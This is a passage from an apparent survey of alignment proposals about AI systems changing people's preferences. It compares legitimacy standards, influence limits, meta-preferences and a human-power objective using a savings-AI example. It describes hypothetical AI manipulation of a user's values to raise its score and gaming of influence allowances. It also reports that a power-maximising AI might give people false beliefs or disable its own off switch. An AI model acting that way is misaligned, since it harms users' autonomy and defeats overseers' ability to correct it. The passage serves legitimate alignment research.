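In *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of forum posts, Nora Ammann instead argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an abstract for a 2023 workshop on AI and moral philosophy, makes the same case. Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns procedures rather than outcomes. A fair election can produce a bad government, and a cult can give its members good taste in music even though the way it changes them is illegitimate.

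In an example adapted from Ammann, two people come to love jazz. A man who suspects he is missing something in it spends weeks listening. A woman joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. They end up with the same taste, so any objection must be to how she got hers. Ammann thinks the difference is how far each of them directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Someone who becomes obsessed with jazz through video recommendations falls somewhere in between.

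By this standard, the AI may treat the woman's worry, because she asked for help and can end the sessions. It must not carry out its plan, because she didn't start that change and doesn't know there is anything to stop. Telling her would remove the second problem, but she would have less reason to stop as her attachment to control faded. Designers could require a month without the AI before it takes over any decision, and have someone else ask her during that month whether she wants to go on. This would catch a change that depended on constant encouragement, but not one that had become permanent.

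Ammann accepts that the standard rules out some good results. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people had a way to back out. She calls her account provisional, and it doesn't yet specify how much self-direction is enough or who should judge.

#### Five limits on an optimiser

*Constructive Alignment* proposes more measurable standards. The AI tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but only through policies that stay within certain limits. The paper sorts preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and one limit concerns conflict between these layers.

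| Limit | What designers would measure | The AI's plan for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | How much the layers of her preferences pull against each other | Probably passes, since wanting control no longer gets in the way of her retirement |
| Reflective endorsement | How dissatisfied she is, at the end, with what happened | Passes, because by then she hardly minds |
| Bounded influence | How far her preferences have moved from a baseline | Depends on how much movement the designers allow |
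| Epistemic integrity | Whether the factual beliefs behind her preferences have become less accurate | Passes if the AI misleads her about nothing |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | How well she keeps her ability to shape her future while the AI is unsure what she wants | May pass once the AI is confident |

Several of these limits allow helpful change. Epistemic integrity permits teaching, and the paper cites research in which correcting students' mistaken theories changed their preferences about education. But only the limit on influence reliably obstructs the AI's plan.

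Say the AI may move the woman's attachment by at most 5 units from a baseline of 15. Her attachment then can't fall below 10, so overriding her for a gain of 10 never pays, however many decisions follow. In general, she is safe if

*c* − allowance ≥ *g*.

Her original attachment, *c*, matters again here, after dropping out of the calculation under the ordinary objective. A woman whose attachment was 1,500 units would be almost completely safe, which a one-off penalty for reshaping can't guarantee.

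She is less safe when the gain from overriding her is close to the loss. If the higher saving rate is worth 14, overriding her as she is scores −1, so the AI leaves her alone. If it first uses its whole allowance, which takes 1 off the score, the result is 14 − 10 − 1 = 3. A maximiser would use the allowance wherever overriding someone was already nearly worthwhile. The limit reduces how much the AI can change people but still lets it choose the changes.

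The limit also doesn't distinguish between the plan and the treatment she asked for, since both move her away from the baseline. The paper describes the cap as limiting how fast she changes, but its formula measures her distance from the baseline at each moment, so slow progress can exceed the cap as easily as a sudden jump. Another part of the limit adds up these distances over time, so a cure for worry that lasted twenty years would add far more to the total than one that wore off in a month.

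Designers would choose the baseline, the tolerances and the distance measure, and the paper openly calls these choices normative. It also distinguishes an AI's own actions from the way designers and institutions set up the interaction. This distinction would help assign blame for something like the town's forty screens, which might come from an optimiser or a product manager. The paper includes no experiments.

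#### Adapting to a changing society

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* is mostly about the opposite danger, that an assistant will hold people to their old values while the world around them changes. It simulates 1,000 people, each with an assistant, and represents each person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space. At every step, people's values shift slightly at random and also move towards their neighbours' values, the values that currently work best in their society, and the assistant's record of what they used to value.

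For one person without neighbours, the paper works out how far her values trail behind a steadily changing society. Measured in steps of that change, the lag is

(1 + α/λ) / *w*,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record of her, and *w* is how fast she learns from her surroundings. At the simulation's default settings (α = λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence. If it updates its record five times as fast, the lag falls to 24. In the simulations, people with strongly influential assistants also took longer to recover from sudden changes, and after an extreme one they stayed badly adapted. They went on using their assistants, which still matched their outdated values.

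The suggested remedy is an assistant that weakens its pull and updates its record of a person more quickly when her values fit her surroundings badly. This would allow more change, but it would let society decide which changes are good. The paper acknowledges that its model can't distinguish healthy adaptation from harmful drift, such as the erosion of human rights protections. If all the woman's neighbours had handed their finances to an AI and were doing well, her attachment to control would count as a poor fit, and her assistant would stop supporting it.

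The assistants in the main model pull people only towards their own pasts, whereas the savings AI picks a new attitude for someone and leads her to it. An extension of the model adds values set by developers, and these make different groups more alike. That is closer to the woman's situation, but unlike the savings AI, the simulated assistants don't change people in order to raise a score.

### Asking people how they want to change

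Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin have proposed taking account of people's *meta-preferences*, which here means their wishes about how their own preferences should change. Carroll and colleagues suggest how an objective could include meta-preferences. In their framework, a person scores what happens in the world, and she could also score changes from one state of mind to another.

The woman might score losing her worry at 6 and losing her attachment to control at −12. The AI would then have a reason to treat the worry, while the plan to reshape and override her would score 10 − 2 − 1 − 12 = −5. Because she has said which changes she wants, a hypothetical ascetic can't veto the treatment, and nobody needs a general theory of legitimate change.

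This protects her only if the AI can't influence what she says. Otherwise the AI can change her wish first and then the attachment, as Zinke described for higher-order preferences in general. Recording her wishes once, before the AI has any contact with her, would prevent that. But it would also lock in her higher-order preferences, holding her at seventy to what she thought at forty about how she should develop.

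A more promising option is to treat only her wishes about how her preferences change as delicate, in the sense used for path-specific objectives, and let her other preferences vary. The AI would get no credit for altering those wishes but could still get credit for the changes she asked for. Designers would have less to protect than if they shielded all her preferences. They would still need a baseline for how her wishes about change would have developed without the AI, and those wishes may be no easier to forecast than her other preferences.

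Asking is also a form of influence. *Constructive Alignment* collects evidence that people's stated preferences vary with whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The woman may never have considered whether she wants to be less attached to control. She might say yes to "Would you like to stop fretting about money?" and no to "Would you like to care less about who controls your money?", even if the AI planned the same conversations either way.

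The AI also needs a rule for changes nobody asks her about. If it may make any change she hasn't ruled out, it can look for one she didn't think of. But if it needs permission for every change, it can hardly discuss a novel with her, because even that could change what she wants.

Even if her answer is clear, the AI's incentives can still be a problem. If her permission only lifts a ban, the AI still gains from weakening her attachment once she agrees, so it has a reason to get her to agree. If the objective rewards the AI for every change she requests, the AI has a reason to encourage requests that are easy to fulfil. A therapist with too few patients faces a similar temptation. Professions deal with it partly by having someone other than the therapist decide whether a patient needs treatment. An AI's designers could similarly assign the questions to a person or a separate system with nothing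 to gain.

Carroll and colleagues mention scoring changes of mind only as a possible extension of their framework and don't test it. *Constructive Alignment* also calls its five limits meta-preferences, but designers set those limits, which needn't match anything the woman has said.

### Rewarding what people are able to do

An AI could also reward itself for keeping people able to get whatever they might come to want, rather than for giving them what they want now. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) made an early case for something like this in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They argued that an AI that tries to satisfy people's intentions will tend to simplify those intentions, because people with simple intentions are easier to satisfy. They proposed scoring human agency separately, defined as how many worthwhile goals people will be able to choose and achieve in future.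 Losing a goal could count so heavily that no economic gain would make up for it.

They wanted AI systems, not people, to assess agency, because people can feel in control when they aren't. This is useful for a woman who has stopped noticing what she can no longer do, but she must also trust the AI's judgement about whether it has disempowered her.

In one simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, a person repeatedly chose among four options with the same average payoff, while an AI slightly raised the appeal of whichever option it rated best. Over 10,000 steps, the person came to choose that option almost every time. When the researchers stopped the AI from lowering an option's value beyond a set limit, the choices stayed more varied, a result they call trivial. Their proposed objective also keeps a term for human approval, so the AI could still gain by changing what people approve of, as long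 as it left their options alone.

#### Counting possible goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, remove that term. Their AI neither knows nor guesses what anyone actually wants. It works from a wide set of goals that a person might have, and for each goal *g* it estimates *V*(*g*), the probability that she would achieve it if she tried. (Here *g* stands for a goal, not for the gain from saving.) The estimate allows for her mistakes, her habits and what other people are likely to do. With the setting they use in their experiment, her power is

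*W* = log₂ *X*, where *X* = Σ *V*(*g*)².

Someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has *X* = 8 and a power of 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability. If she instead had four goals and could achieve whichever one she chose only half the time, *X* would be 4 × ¼ = 1 and her power would be 0 bits, the same as if she had a single certain outcome.

Suppose the woman could choose among eight saving rates, and count only her power over that choice.

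| What the AI does | Welfare score if the higher rate is worth 10 | Her power over the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Respects her choice | 0 | 3 bits |
| Overrides her as she is | −5 | 0 bits |
| Reshapes her, then respects her choice | −1 | 3 bits |
| Reshapes her, then overrides her | 7 | 0 bits |

The AI gains nothing here by making her want less, because the sum covers the goals she *might* have. If she stops caring who sets the rate, all eight outcomes stay on the list, and taking seven of them away lowers the sum by as much as it did before. Heitzig and Potham don't discuss this case, but it follows from their definition. It also makes no difference whether the higher rate would be worth 10 units to her or 20.

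The objective allows many kinds of help. Teaching her about pensions makes her more likely to achieve what she sets out to do, and so does treating a worry that keeps her from opening her post. Her tastes may change in the process without affecting the score. The AI has much less reason to help with a change that adds nothing to her abilities, such as learning to enjoy painting after giving up hope of being a pop star.

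#### Power now and power later

The AI might still override her for the sake of what she can do later. Its reward falls each period by roughly 1/*X*, if we ignore a small further adjustment. Suppose that at her chosen rate she has eight options now but only two in old age, and that the AI weights both periods equally.

| What the AI does | Options now | Options in old age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
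| Leaves all eight rates open | 8 | 2 | −1/8 − 1/2 = −0.625 |
| Sets the rate itself | 1 | 8 | −1 − 1/8 = −1.125 |
| Removes the four lowest rates | 4 | 8 | −1/4 − 1/8 = −0.375 |

The formula strongly protects the last bit of choice, so the AI doesn't take over completely. But the AI still takes away the four lowest rates, including the one she wants. How much she minds can't change this, because the objective doesn't count it. An AI that respected her preferences would at least have had to weigh it.

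The same formula protects people from losing their last choice for the benefit of others. When a person goes from two options to one, her term rises from 1/2 to 1. Someone else with two or more options contributes at most 1/2, so even an enormous increase in their power can't make up for her loss.

Heitzig and Potham list other behaviour that people might not like. The AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs helped them coordinate and so achieve more. It might also disable its own off switch if it thought people would lose too much by using it. The objective removes the AI's motive to make people easier to satisfy, but leaves other motives for influencing them.

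Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid, where a locked door separated a simulated human from the square it was trying to reach. The robot didn't know the human's goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without the robot knowing what the human wants. The human's goal never changed, though, so the experiment didn't test what the robot would do if it could change that goal. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people and for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

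#### People who would rather not have control

A monk who has given his life to obedience, or a woman who is tired of dealing with pensions, might object that an AI like this would force unwanted choices on them. The objective doesn't count the woman's relief when somebody else takes over, and the AI might spend money on keeping open an investment option she will never use when that money could have gone into her pension.

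Part of the objection disappears if she can take her savings back from the AI at any time, as people can from a fund manager. She can then still bring about all eight outcomes, so her power stays at 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham also calculate that the AI would offer only as many options as a person could handle without making too many mistakes, which is better than the town's forty screens.

Permanently giving up control is harder to accommodate. In a simple case they analyse, where people give the wrong command about a tenth of the time, the AI asks for confirmation twice before obeying an irreversible command. It eventually obeys because a person whose commands never take effect has no power over the matter. A man who wants to become a monk could put up with two extra questions. But a lifelong vow removes far more future options than a single irreversible act, so the AI might keep asking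 for much longer, or refuse. Even those who think sovereignty is valuable in itself might wonder why an AI should have a say in whether he becomes a monk.

The objective could also leave the woman able to choose any of the eight rates but no longer interested in choosing. Years of good service from the AI might make her care less about control without lowering her power, provided she could still manage the money if she tried. If she forgot how, her power without the AI would fall, but the AI might not count this as a loss while it expected to be there to help. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan as if it might at any moment start to act at random, or even against people's power. It would then have a reason to keep her able to run her own savings, even if she never wanted to again.
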